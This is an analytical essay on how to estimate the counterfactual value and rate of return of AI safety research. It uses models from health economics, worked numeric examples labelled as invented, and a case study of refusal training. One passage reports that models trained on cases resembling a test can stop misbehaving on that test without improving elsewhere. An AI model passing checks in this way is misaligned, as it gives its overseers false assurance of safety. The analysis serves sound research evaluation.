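Much AI safety research might well have been done by someone else if the original group hadn't done it, because researchers attack the same few chatbots, read the same papers and notice the same failures within days of a model's release. But the historical record is a poor measure of how often this would have happened. Once a group publishes, its rivals often drop the project, and their half-finished work never appears. A similar paper three months later may also be an imitation rather than evidence that someone else would have had the idea independently.

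Duplicate work is sometimes useful. Three Western teams produced good Covid-19 vaccines at about the same time, and without any one of them there would still have been two. But the world needed more doses than one manufacturer could make. A second jailbreak defence can likewise be worth having if it stops attacks that get past the first.

Doing work that someone else would have done can also free them to do something else. In one of Sempere's examples, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets. Otherwise, Britain's aid department would have spent $500,000 on them. The department instead spends that money on something half as valuable. The foundation's effect is its $1 million, minus the department's $500,000, plus $250,000 for what the department did instead, or $750,000. A safety group whose paper pre-empts a rival's should get similar credit for whatever the rival did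 with the time it saved.

### The speed-up model

Most useful techniques would probably have been developed eventually without the research, so the research made them available sooner. Lawyers use the term "acceleration cases" for similar situations, in which a defendant only hastens a harm that was about to happen anyway.

Suppose a safeguard starts working in month *a*, and would have started in month *b* without the research. Before month *a*, neither world has the safeguard. After month *b*, both do. The two worlds differ only in between, so if the safeguard avoids the same amount of harm every month:

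Benefit = harm avoided per month × months gained (*b* − *a*)

In the invented case of the fraud filter, the company's engineers replaced their training examples with the researchers' better ones in May. Suppose the better examples prevent $100,000 in losses a month, and that without the research the engineers would have collected equally good ones from banned accounts by November. The research then brought the improvement forward by six months and prevented $600,000 in losses. An evaluator who credited it with five years of the filter's improved performance would claim $6 million, ten times too much.

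The formula needs adjusting if the replacement would have been worse. If the engineers' own examples would have avoided only $80,000 of harm a month, the research should still be credited with $20,000 a month after November, until somebody would have improved those examples to match. The harm per month may also change as more people use chatbots, so evaluators should use figures from the months in question.

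The relevant measure is how much earlier the safeguard came into use, which may be much less than how much earlier the technique was discovered. If a paper describes a filter a year before any other paper does, but the company refuses to install one until it is embarrassed by press coverage 18 months after the first paper, the year's lead did not bring the filter into use any sooner.

### Estimating the months gained

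Nobody can observe month *b*, but evaluators can narrow it down from three directions.

Rival teams are the most direct source of evidence. Evaluators can ask who else was working on the problem when the paper came out and how far they had got, then check the answers against dated drafts, grant applications and code. The more rivals there were, the sooner one of them was likely to find the method. If each rival has a 5% chance of finding it in any given month, independently of the others, two rivals would need about ten months on average, and ten would need about two and a half.

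Commercial demand helps to show whether companies would have paid for the work themselves. They have more reason to fund a method that stops a chatbot from insulting customers, which makes the product easier to sell, than one that guards against a rare catastrophe but annoys ordinary users in the meantime. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Although he was describing the race to build capable models, a few months is a reasonable first guess for how much later a safeguard that customers want would have appeared without the research. It is probably too short for one that they don't want.

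Dated independent work is the best check on whether a safeguard would have existed without the research. Suppose a paper introduced a method in March, and another team finished the same method in July without having seen the paper. The method would have existed by July at the latest, so the research brought it forward by at most four months. Evaluators have to confirm that the second team was independent, for example by finding code it wrote before March.

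The result should be a range of possibilities. An evaluator might think there was a 50% chance that the safeguard would have arrived in the same month anyway, a 30% chance that it would have come six months later, and a 20% chance of two years later. The expected gain is:

(0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 6) + (0.2 × 24) = 6.6 months

Nearly three-quarters of that comes from the least likely possibility, so the evaluator should spend most of the remaining time checking it. The most likely possibility is that the research gained nothing.

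### A large act with a small effect

The size of an act can be a poor guide to how many months it gains. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building it, until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", and it was a major sacrifice for a company in a close race.

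The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modeled the effect of the pause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which the group thought was slightly too low. That is about one-twentieth of the six weeks, partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new model to help build later ones. This may be a bigger sacrifice than it looks, because the wait would apply to each new model, while the pretraining delay happens only once. If the company kept it up throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, the same forecasters expect a median delay of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research and about four weeks to the automation of nearly all office work.

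These are outputs of a model with many uncertain inputs, and nobody will be able to check them against what happens. Amodei also wanted the pause mainly to allow time to improve the AI model's alignment and the security of its parameters, rather than for the postponement itself. If that work succeeds, it could be worth far more than three days, and an evaluator would have to estimate that benefit separately.

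### What experts can tell us

When documents don't settle whether a technique would have appeared anyway, evaluators usually ask experts. Researchers have rarely tested how reliable these judgements are, but there is some evidence on the related question of whether experts agree about what research is worth doing.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines whether AI models can judge safety research proposals by comparing their judgements with those of humans. A model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They had 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, or about six minutes per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

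Before the discussions, researchers agreed 53% of the time about which of two proposals was better, when chance would give 50%. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time on judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident, but only 49% of the time across all levels of confidence, so the discussions did not increase agreement overall.

The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, drawn from 50 of the 135. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They compared that researcher's choice with the scores of others who had not been in the same discussion, and estimated that human experts agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. The best AI model agreed with them 60% of the time.

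The 77% measures agreement rather than accuracy, which can't be measured because nobody knows which proposals would have reduced harm. It also describes the clearest cases, since the study had already set aside most of the doubtful ones. The estimate rests on 85 pairs, which would give a margin of error of about nine percentage points if the pairs were unrelated. Some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so the real margin is probably larger. All the researchers came from two organisations, so they may share the same mistakes.

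The reasons for disagreement are more useful to an evaluator. About 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and ease differently. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal.

Experts will probably disagree about what would have happened without the research at least as much as they disagree about research proposals. Evaluators can get more reliable answers by asking narrower questions. For example, they can ask a rival team in which month it would have had a working version, which the team knows something about, instead of asking how valuable the paper was, which is likely to produce an opinion about the field. Experts should answer alone and give their reasons before any discussion. Both sides also have a stake in the answer, since the paper's authors will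 tend to think it was ahead of its time and company engineers will tend to think they had nearly built the safeguard already.

### How safety research could increase harm

Participants in the dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that safety research may have increased harm. This argument has several versions.

Safety research may also speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Methods that make a model do what people want also make it more useful to customers and to the company's own programmers. The company then earns more, spends the money on more powerful models, and reaches dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving less time for anyone to prepare. The longest-running dispute about this effect is over reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers.

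Each step is open to doubt. Some safety work has little commercial use, and a company that wants a useful model would probably have developed a useful method anyway. Reaching advanced AI sooner is not always worse either, because if computing power accumulates while AI methods stand still, a later breakthrough could cause a more sudden jump in capabilities. But anyone who defends safety research by saying that companies would have found the profitable methods themselves cannot also credit the research with those methods.

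Safety research can also increase risk by leading a company to release a model it would otherwise have withheld. Suppose a company will release a model if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 5%. This limit is higher than the public would choose, because the company bears only part of the harm from a disaster. The model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so the company would withhold it. Safety research lowers the chance to 4%, so the company releases the model, and the public faces a 4% risk instead of none.

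The argument assumes that the company would have withheld the more dangerous model without the research. If the chance that it would have released the model anyway is *q*, the risk without the research is 10% × *q*, and the research reduces the risk whenever *q* is more than 40%. Someone who thinks competition would have forced the release will see a clear benefit, while someone who trusts the company to keep to its limit will see a harm. The calculation should also include the good that a released model does.

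False assurance is a worse problem, because then the company's 4% figure may be wrong. Research can remove the failures that people notice and leave the cause in place. Anthropic's experiments with fictional dilemmas showed that training on cases like the test can nearly eliminate misbehaviour on the test without improving behaviour elsewhere. A household robot that keeps injuring people won't sell. If researchers prevent those injuries without fixing the underlying fault, the robot's maker may sell millions and discover the fault when it is much more dangerous.

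How much this matters depends on whether AI fails gradually or suddenly. If serious failures grow out of small ones, fixing the small ones makes people safer at every stage. If a model can behave well until it is capable enough to do great damage, partial fixes may remove the only warnings. But safety research is also how people find out that their assurances of safety are false.

A last version of the argument is that where no law requires a costly safeguard, cautious companies may install it and slow down while reckless ones skip it and take the lead. This assumes the safeguard slows a company down, which is doubtful when customers want it. The argument also supports regulation, and regulators need research to know what to require.

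### Subtracting the harm

An assessor can treat these effects in the same way as the benefits. If research brings something harmful forward, the speed-up model gives the cost:

Net benefit = (harm avoided per month × months gained) − (harm added per month × months brought forward)

Suppose the researchers' method in the fraud filter example also makes the chatbot better at following instructions, and this improvement arrives four months sooner than it otherwise would have. If scammers use it to take an extra $50,000 a month, they take an extra $200,000 over the four months, which reduces the benefit of the research from $600,000 to $400,000.

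The benefits and harms of safety research need to be judged by the same standard of what would have happened anyway. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy and release a dangerous language model, when one release is enough to cause all the damage. By the but-for test, none of them did any harm. A safety group that uses this test to dismiss its side effects can't also claim a full Shapley share of its benefits.

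Assessors should also avoid subtracting the same harm twice. If a trial compared real losses with and without a filter, the result already includes any losses from users who became careless because they trusted the filter. The trial would not capture harm from a company's decision to release its next model early because the filter had worked so well, so that harm needs a separate entry. The best evidence for such an entry would be an internal record in which the company gives the safety result as a reason for the earlier date.

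An assessor will rarely have good enough numbers to calculate a piece of research's net effect on the risk of catastrophe, but can still work out the break-even point. Suppose the research lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and each month that dangerous AI arrives sooner raises it by 0.05 points. The research then does more harm than good if it speeds up AI by more than two months. If the AI Futures Project is roughly right that a six-week pause in one company's pretraining shifts the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a few days, a single paper is unlikely to shift it by two months, though a technique that made the whole industry more profitable might.

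## Calculating the return: the method of medical research applied to AI safety

A funder who has estimated the harm, the safeguard's effect and the months gained still has to combine these estimates and compare the result with the cost of the research. Health economists have done this kind of calculation for medical research since at least 1979, and some of their early results were far too high.

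### From a research idea to better health

The Payback Framework, which Martin Buxton and Stephen Hanney published in 1996, is the most common way to trace what health research achieves. Greenhalgh, Raftery and colleagues (2016), in *Research impact*, report that 27 of 110 studies of such effects had used it. Hanney, Grant and colleagues (2004), in *Proposed methods for reviewing the outcomes of health research*, adapted it for a British charity, the Arthritis Research Campaign. It has seven stages, and two "interfaces" where researchers deal with funders or with people who might use their work. The right-hand column applies it to the invented fraud filter:

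| Step | What happens | Fraud filter |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 0 | Somebody identifies a topic | Researchers notice that chatbots miss disguised requests |
| Interface A | A funder selects the project | A foundation approves a grant |
| Stage 1 | Inputs | Money, staff, earlier papers |
| Stage 2 | Research | The group trains and tests a small model |
| Stage 3 | Primary outputs | A paper, examples, newly trained researchers |
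| Interface B | Dissemination | The group presents its work to engineers |
| Stage 4 | Secondary outputs | A company uses the examples in its filter |
| Stage 5 | Adoption | The filter runs on users' requests |
| Stage 6 | Final outcomes | Scammers take less money |

The framework also sorts benefits into five categories: knowledge, better-targeted future research and greater capacity to do it, better policies and products, health, and wider economic gains. The first two appear at stage 3, policies and products at stage 4, and health and economic gains only at stage 6. A safety group that reports its papers and its former students' careers has shown benefits as far as stage 3.

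Evaluators gather evidence for each stage from documents, interviews and citation counts. In one of the charity's pilot studies, a database search found that a clinical guideline had cited a project without the researchers' knowledge. In another, companies had done a lot of further work based on the research but had not produced anything they could sell. The framework lets evaluators credit the second project for informing later research while recording that it achieved little else.

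Case studies like these are a poor guide to the average grant. Hanney and colleagues planned to concentrate on projects with a reasonable chance of showing results, and one of the aims was to find "good news stories" for the charity's fundraising. Case studies are also slow to produce, and the framework does not put a monetary value on anything, despite its name. Economists who want a rate of return usually study a whole field of research instead.

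### Why the "exceptional returns" looked too good

In a top-down calculation, economists measure how much a nation's health has improved, put a price on the improvement, and credit research with a fraction of it. In 2000, an American initiative called Funding First valued the fall in deaths from heart disease and strokes between 1970 and 1990 at $1.5 trillion a year and credited research with a third of that. According to Raftery, Hanney and Greenhalgh (2016), in *Models and applications for measuring the impact of health research*, the results suggested "exceptional returns" of nearly 20 times the investment. The consultancy Access Economics produced similar studies in Australia, and a later one put the return on heart research at 509%.

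*The Economic Benefits of Research* (Sussex, 2012) called the American and Australian rates of return "implausibly large". There are several reasons to agree. The studies assumed what fraction of the health gains came from research, and people also live longer because they are better off. The Australian studies assumed 50% and acknowledged having no evidence for it. One of them valued a year of life at about £124,000, five times what British economists later used. Neither the Australian studies nor Funding First's headline figures subtracted the cost of delivering the treatments.

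Timing was a problem too. The first Australian study compared research spending with health gains in the same year, which assumed that research improves health immediately. Later studies assumed a delay of 40 years, so they had to forecast how healthy Australians would be in the 2030s and 2040s.

Researchers could easily repeat these mistakes with AI. They could take the fall in incidents per unit of usage that Trout and colleagues calculated, credit half of it to safety research, multiply by a high cost per incident and report an exceptional return.

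Bottom-up studies start with particular treatments. Economists count the patients who received each one, multiply by the benefit per patient, and subtract the cost. This avoids guessing how much of a nation's health is due to research, but it needs far more data. Raftery and colleagues describe a study of 28 large clinical trials funded by an American government institute. The study found a return of 46% a year, but only eight of the 28 trials had adequate data.

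### The British cancer study, step by step

The clearest bottom-up example is *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* (Glover, Buxton and colleagues, 2014). Glover and colleagues first added up what British public bodies and charities spent on cancer research between 1970 and 2009, which was about £15 billion in 2011/12 prices. Some funders had no separate figure for cancer, so Glover and colleagues assumed that it made up 10% of those funders' health research. The total includes research that led nowhere, as it must, because a funder pays for the failures too.

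Next they chose which interventions to count by looking for cancers that had become less common, screening programmes that caught cancer early, and cancers that more people now survived. This gave them seven areas: less smoking; screening for cervical, breast and bowel cancer; and treatment of breast, bowel and prostate cancer. They assumed that everything else in cancer care had produced benefits equal to its cost.

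They measured benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in a state that people rate half as good counts as 0.5. For each treatment, they multiplied the gain per patient, taken from published studies, by the number of new patients. The seven areas produced 5.9 million QALYs between 1991 and 2010.

They valued each QALY at £25,000, the middle of the range that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) normally accepts when it decides whether a treatment is worth its price. Subtracting what the National Health Service (NHS) spent to deliver the interventions gives the net monetary benefit:

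(5.93 million × £25,000) − £23.8 billion ≈ £124 billion

Subtracting the cost of treatment makes a large difference in some cases. Better prostate cancer treatment produced 339,000 QALYs, worth about £8.5 billion, but it cost £8.4 billion, so almost nothing was left. Reduced smoking produced about half of all the QALYs and saved the NHS money, so it accounted for 65% of the net benefit. Drug companies' research spending doesn't need to be counted separately, because the NHS pays for it through drug prices.

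The £124 billion came from research worldwide, so Glover and colleagues had to estimate Britain's share. They used 22 British clinical guidelines on cancer, which tell doctors how to treat the disease and list the research behind the advice. They extracted 4,416 references from the guidelines with a computer program and matched 4,051 of them to a database that records where authors work. The British share was 17%. This is an attribution share, the fraction of a benefit credited to one body of research.

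Glover and colleagues also used the guidelines to estimate the elapsed time, the delay between funding research and patients getting healthier. The cited papers were eight years old on average when the guidelines came out. The researchers added about seven years for the time from funding to publication and from a guideline's advice to its use, bringing the total to 15 years.

Finally, they calculated the internal rate of return. This is the yearly interest rate at which the research money would have had to grow to match the benefits. In symbols, it is the rate *r* that makes these two sums equal:

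Sum of [spending in year *t* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*] = sum of [17% × net benefit in year *t* + 15 ÷ (1 + *r*)^(*t* + 15)]

The rate of return was 10.1%, well above the 3.5% that the British government requires of its investments. The headline totals of £15 billion in spending and £124 billion in benefits can't be compared directly, because the calculation sets the benefits of 1991 to 2010 against the spending of 1976 to 1995. That spending averaged £266 million a year, a total of about £5.3 billion. Seventeen per cent of the benefit is about £21 billion, or four times that spending.

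### What moves the answer

A simpler version shows how each number affects the return. Imagine that funders spent all the money on one day and that all the benefits arrived on one day *T* years later:

Benefit ÷ cost = (1 + *r*)^*T*

With a return of 10% and a wait of 15 years, the benefits are 1.10¹⁵, or about 4.2 times the cost. If Britain's share of the credit were half as large, they would be 2.1 times the cost, and the return would fall to about 5%. The lump-sum version stays surprisingly close to the results that Glover and colleagues got from their yearly figures:

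| Change | Return, lump-sum version | Return, cancer study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Share of 10% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Share of 25% | 12.9% | 13.0% |
| Wait of 10 years | 15.4% | 14.6% |
| Wait of 20 years | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| No benefit from less smoking | 2.6% | 2.4% |

By the same arithmetic, British research would have missed the government's 3.5% threshold if its true share was below about 7%, and lost money if the share was below about 4%.

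The last row is the most worrying because the return falls below the threshold without the benefits of less smoking, and the link between research and smoking is the hardest to measure. Researchers showed that smoking causes cancer, but people quit partly because of the taxes, laws and changing habits that followed. Glover and colleagues reply that it is implausible that smoking would have fallen in the same way without any evidence of harm. That is fair, but it doesn't show how much of the fall to credit to cancer research.

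### A disease where smoking matters less

To find out how much the result depended on smoking, Glover, Montague and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research*, repeated the calculation for arthritis, osteoporosis, back pain and similar conditions. Funders had spent £1.4 billion between 1978 and 1997. New treatments and practices produced 871,000 QALYs and a net benefit of £16 billion between 1994 and 2013. Assuming that 30% of the benefit came from British research and that it arrived 16 years after the spending, the return was about 7%.

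This study also shows how much the method of counting citations matters. The 30% came from counting a paper as British if any of its authors worked in Britain. If every country counted this way, the shares would add up to more than 100%, because papers written by authors in several countries would be counted more than once. Dividing each paper among its authors gave 25%, and using only the corresponding author's address gave 24%. Glover and colleagues thought 30% seemed high and did not test anything higher. With a share of 20%, the return would be 4.5%.

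The price of a QALY affected the result even more. One analysis had found that the NHS could produce an extra QALY for about £13,000. At that price, the return on the research is 0.8%, compared with 12.9% at £60,000, a figure used for judging government policies.

Some of the benefit might have come without the research. The average hospital stay for a hip replacement fell from 12.7 days in 1999 to 5.7 days by 2013. Clinical experts told the team that hospitals may have wanted shorter stays to save money, and that research supported the change by showing that patients did no worse. Leaving out the savings from shorter stays for hip and knee replacements lowers the return to 5.5%. Evaluators would face the same difficulty if an AI company wanted a cheaper safeguard and found a paper to justify it.

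### Gains to the wider economy

Medical research can also make a country richer, for example by attracting drug companies. Buxton, Hanney and colleagues (2008), in *Medical Research*, estimated a 9% return from better health for research on heart disease, and added about 30% for the wider economy. The evidence for the 30% was thin. Sussex lists six studies, all about agriculture, that put the economic return on public research between 20% and 67%. A second calculation, based on how much extra research drug companies do when public funding rises, gave 26% to 34%.

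Later work reduced the 30% to 17%, so the total return for the three groups of diseases is now 24% to 27%, most of which does not come from improvements in patients' health.

The wider gains also depend heavily on what economists count. *A macroeconomic assessment of the impact of medical research expenditure* (Smith, Channon and colleagues, 2019) found a 46% return on a research centre in Oxford from income and jobs, before counting any benefit to patients. But many other ways of spending £98 million in the region would also have created jobs.

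Funders of AI safety research who want to prevent harm should leave commercial gains out of the total return, or at least report them separately, because techniques that make AI companies richer may also add to the risk.

### Criticisms and replies

*The impact generated by publicly and charity-funded research in the United Kingdom* (Gomes and Stavropoulou, 2019) reviewed 13 studies of what such research had achieved. All 13 reported good results and received at least some of their funding from an organisation they were assessing. Gomes and Stavropoulou judged that only one had a low risk of bias and that none could establish cause and effect. They rated the cancer study as having a moderate risk of bias, and its worst score was for how it selected what to count.

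That mark is partly deserved. Glover and colleagues looked for the areas with the largest health gains. Expensive treatments in other areas may have cost more than they were worth, which would make the true return lower. But the study compared the gains from those few areas with the cost of all cancer research, so any valuable treatments it left out would make the true return higher. Glover and colleagues say they don't know which effect is larger.

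The researchers concede that they have no formal evidence of cause and effect, and that some or all of the treatments might have reached British patients without any British research. But they think it unlikely that the same benefits would have arrived at the same time. In the musculoskeletal study, they add that clinical trials had shown the individual treatments to work, but a trial can't show when patients would have got the treatment without British research. The 17% share for cancer overstates what British research added if foreign researchers would have filled the gap at once, and it could be far too low if the British work was indispensable.

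The returns for cancer, heart disease and musculoskeletal disease were 10%, 9% and 7%. Glover and colleagues find this similarity somewhat reassuring because the spending and treatments were so different, and they know of nothing in the method that would produce it. But it is a weak check, because all three studies used the same price for a QALY and the same way of estimating Britain's share, so a mistake in either would affect all of them.

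These returns are also averages. The average could be 10% even if the last million pounds achieved nothing, and a funder deciding whether to give another million needs to know what the last million achieved. Greenhalgh and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the cancer study, accept that the figures "depend on subjective, qualitative judgements".

### The same sum for an invented safeguard

The numbers in this hypothetical example are invented. Three lines of research helped produce a safeguard against one kind of AI misuse.

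1. Without the safeguard, people would commit 10,000 harmful acts a year with AI.
2. They use products that have the safeguard for 60% of these acts, or 6,000.
3. The safeguard blocks half of those, or 3,000.
4. People carry out 40% of the blocked acts by other means, which is displacement. That leaves 1,800 acts avoided a year.
5. The research brought the safeguard forward by nine months, so it prevented 1,800 × 9/12 = 1,350 acts.
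6. The three lines of research contributed equally, so each gets credit for 450.

As one formula:

10,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) × 0.75 × ⅓ = 450

To calculate the return, evaluators need to know how much the harm would have cost and how much it cost to prevent. If each act costs its victim $2,000, the 1,350 acts would have cost $2.7 million. Running the safeguard for the extra nine months costs $600,000, including the cost to users it wrongly refuses. The net benefit is $2.1 million, and one line of research's share is $700,000. If that research cost $350,000, its benefit is twice its cost.

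If a benefit worth twice the cost arrived two years after the money was spent, the return would be 41% a year. If it took 15 years, as in the cancer study, the return would be less than 5% a year. Safety research can reach a product within months, so its yearly returns may be much higher than those of medical research even when each dollar achieves less. Evaluators should therefore also report the ratio of benefit to cost.

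The calculation should also include the failures, as the cancer study's did. If a foundation had to fund ten such lines of research to get one that worked, it spent $3.5 million to gain $700,000.

### Which input matters most

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling the number of harmful acts, the months gained or the attribution share doubles the answer. What matters is how uncertain each input is. Here are some plausible ranges, changing one input at a time:

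| Input | Range | Acts credited to one line |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts a year | 5,000 to 20,000 | 225 to 900 |
| Acts using protected products | 40% to 80% | 300 to 600 |
| Share of those blocked | 30% to 70% | 270 to 630 |
| Blocked acts displaced | 80% to 20% | 150 to 600 |
| Months gained | 0 to 24 | 0 to 1,200 |
| Attribution share | one-sixth to one-half | 225 to 675 |

The number of months gained matters most, and it is the only input here that could reduce the estimated return to zero. A company could spend a year measuring precisely how many requests its safeguard blocks and barely narrow the range of what the research achieved. It would do better to spend the money finding out how close its own engineers were to building the same safeguard.

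Unlike errors in the other inputs, an error in displacement matters more when the estimate is high, because the formula uses the share of acts that people *don't* carry out elsewhere. If evaluators estimate that 40% of acts are displaced and the true figure is 44%, their answer is only 7% too high. If they estimate 90% and the true figure is 95%, their answer is twice as high as it should be.

Combining all the worst values in the table gives zero, and combining all the best gives almost 9,000. Neither result is likely, because all six estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose evaluators are 90% sure that each of the six factors is correct to within a multiple of 1.5. If the errors are independent and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, they can be about 90% sure that the product is correct to within a multiple of 1.5^√6, or 2.7. That gives a range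 of roughly 170 to 1,200 acts.

### Counting the same doubt twice

It is better to use the best estimate for each factor and show the uncertainty in the final range than to be cautious at every step. Because the factors are multiplied together, reducing each of the six by 20% to be safe lowers the answer from 450 to 118.

A more common mistake is to reduce the answer twice for the same reason. The nine months might be the average of a 50% chance that the company would have had the safeguard just as early anyway and a 50% chance that it would have taken another 18 months. An evaluator who then halves the 450 because the company might have built the safeguard anyway is adjusting for a possibility that the nine months already includes.

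The attribution share can cause the same problem. Dividing by three is correct if all three lines of research together brought the safeguard forward by nine months. But if evaluators estimated that the safeguard would have arrived nine months later without this one line, while the other two continued, the nine months and the resulting difference of 1,350 acts are already this line's own effect. Dividing by three would then remove the other lines' contribution a second time.

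Raftery and colleagues describe a possible case of this in a Canadian study of heart research. The study credited Canada with 6% of the health gains and also assumed that only 70% of those gains came from medical research. But it had calculated the gains by adding up the measured benefits of treatments that research had produced, so it isn't clear why the 70% was needed. The study found a return of 21% over a delay of 13 years. In the lump-sum version, removing the 70% would raise the return to about 24%.

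### What carries over poorly

For most cancer treatments, researchers had measured how much the average patient gained, often in a randomised trial. The 50% in the invented example would probably come from a developer's own test rather than a trial on real users. In that respect, AI safety research is more like the research on smoking, which was the least certain part of the cancer study, than the research on cancer drugs.

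AI companies also have nothing like clinical guidelines. A guideline lists the evidence behind advice that doctors across the country follow, so its references show roughly which research mattered. The nearest equivalent for a commercial model is the citations in its system card, which the company chooses itself. Even a good set of citations would divide the credit only among papers, though much of the work behind a safeguard may be unpublished engineering.

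The cost of an AI safeguard is also harder to isolate than the cost of a drug. The NHS knows what it pays for a cancer drug, and that price covers the manufacturer's research. A chatbot subscription pays for the whole product, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is spent on the safeguard.

The biggest difference from medical research is that attackers share ways to evade a safeguard, whereas a cancer can become resistant to a drug in one patient without spreading that resistance to other patients' cancers. Suppose attackers get better at evasion, and the share of acts that the hypothetical safeguard blocks therefore halves every six months. Over the nine months gained, it would block 31% of acts on average instead of 50%, and the credit for one line of research would fall from 450 acts to about 280.

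Even that estimate may be too high, because it assumes that attackers improve at the same pace whether or not the safeguard exists, so that a version released later would have been just as weak by the same date. If they learn only by attacking the safeguard itself, releasing it nine months earlier means they also defeat it nine months earlier. The later version would still have worked after the earlier one had stopped working, and over several years the two would have blocked the same number of acts. In that case the research prevented nothing, unless the company used the extra nine months to learn from the attacks and build something better.

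## Has refusal training reduced harm?

Refusal training is a good safeguard to test these methods on, because the companies behind the most popular chatbots all use it and it came partly from published safety research.

### From backflips to refusals

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. After about 900 answers the robot could do one, although nobody had written a definition of a backflip. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback. For a chatbot it works like this:

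1. People read two replies to the same request and choose the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score *r*. The predicted chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B)), so a reply that leads by 2 points should win 88% of the time.
3. The chatbot writes practice replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from how it wrote before.

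If people regularly choose a polite refusal over a working scam, the chatbot learns to refuse similar requests.

In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the replies of a small model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A few months later, Anthropic described an assistant trained on two sets of human preferences, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT, which it released that November, and Google and Meta reported using human feedback in 2023. Companies almost certainly adopted the technique, since they described it in their papers and employed some of the people who had developed it.

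It is less clear that they needed it to get refusals. By 2020, Facebook researchers had already trained a chatbot to change the subject when a user wrote something offensive. They used imitation, which means training a model on examples of good replies so that it writes similar ones.

### The dispute over human feedback

Some people who worry about AI risk think this research did more harm than good. They argue that human feedback turned an erratic text generator into a product that ordinary people wanted, and that ChatGPT's success then drew money and competitors into the race to build more powerful AI. Others make the milder criticism that companies would have developed the method anyway.

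Christiano has defended the research on human feedback. He argued that safety researchers do a tiny share of the work that makes AI more capable and a much larger share of the work that makes it safe, so any accidental speed-up should be small compared with the good they do. He also thought imitation worked nearly as well as human feedback for early commercial models, so the research can't have mattered much to sales. He expected it to matter more later, because companies would need a basic method before they could work on harder problems. If powerful AI arrived suddenly, it would help that their engineers already knew how to use human feedback.

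He did accept that his work could turn out to be harmful, as the critics describe, by making advanced AI more profitable to develop. A good reply to his argument about numbers is that a few safety researchers could speed up AI as much as a far larger group if they understand something the rest of the field has missed. Human feedback may be an example, since a handful of people worked on it before it became standard.

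Much of the disagreement comes down to what companies would have done without the research:

| Without the research, companies would have released | Effect on misuse | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| The same chatbots in the same month, with equally good refusals | None | None |
| Chatbots just as early, with worse refusals | Less misuse | None |
| Chatbots later, with equally good refusals | Misuse starts sooner | Faster |

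In the last row, we can't credit refusals with reducing harm during the months gained, because there would otherwise have been no chatbot to misuse. The two criticisms are also hard to combine, because if companies would have developed the method in the same month anyway, the research didn't speed up the race. Christiano's point about imitation similarly weakens his own case, because if imitation was nearly as good, the research did little to improve early refusals either.

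Researchers could settle part of this by training one copy of a model by imitation and another with human feedback, on the same budget. They would then test both copies on messages from banned scam accounts and with ordinary customers. If customers strongly preferred the copy trained with human feedback, that would support the claim that human feedback made chatbots sell. The research's defenders would have a stronger case if the copies differed mainly in what they refused.

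The rest of the answer is in company records. Release plans from 2021 and 2022 would show whether OpenAI or Google held back a chatbot because it behaved badly, and investment papers would show whether ChatGPT's success led to more spending. One public clue is Galactica, a language model for scientists that Meta put online in November 2022. Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days of criticism. At least one large company was therefore willing to release a model with poor safeguards, which favours the middle row, but the quick withdrawal suggests that it wouldn't have kept such a model online for long.

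### Novices and biology tasks

How much harm refusals can prevent depends largely on uplift, which two studies published in February 2026 measured for novices in biology.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet without AI. Everyone worked independently in a laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Four people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%).

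This result is weak evidence that models don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 40.4% of people with models and 18.8% of the others to succeed. So few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

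The answer may also have changed since. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, including several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. If newer models give more uplift, there is more harm for refusals to prevent.

The trial can't show whether the models' safeguards prevent harm. The models ran without their safety classifiers, a kind of filter, and no group used a version with stronger or weaker refusals.

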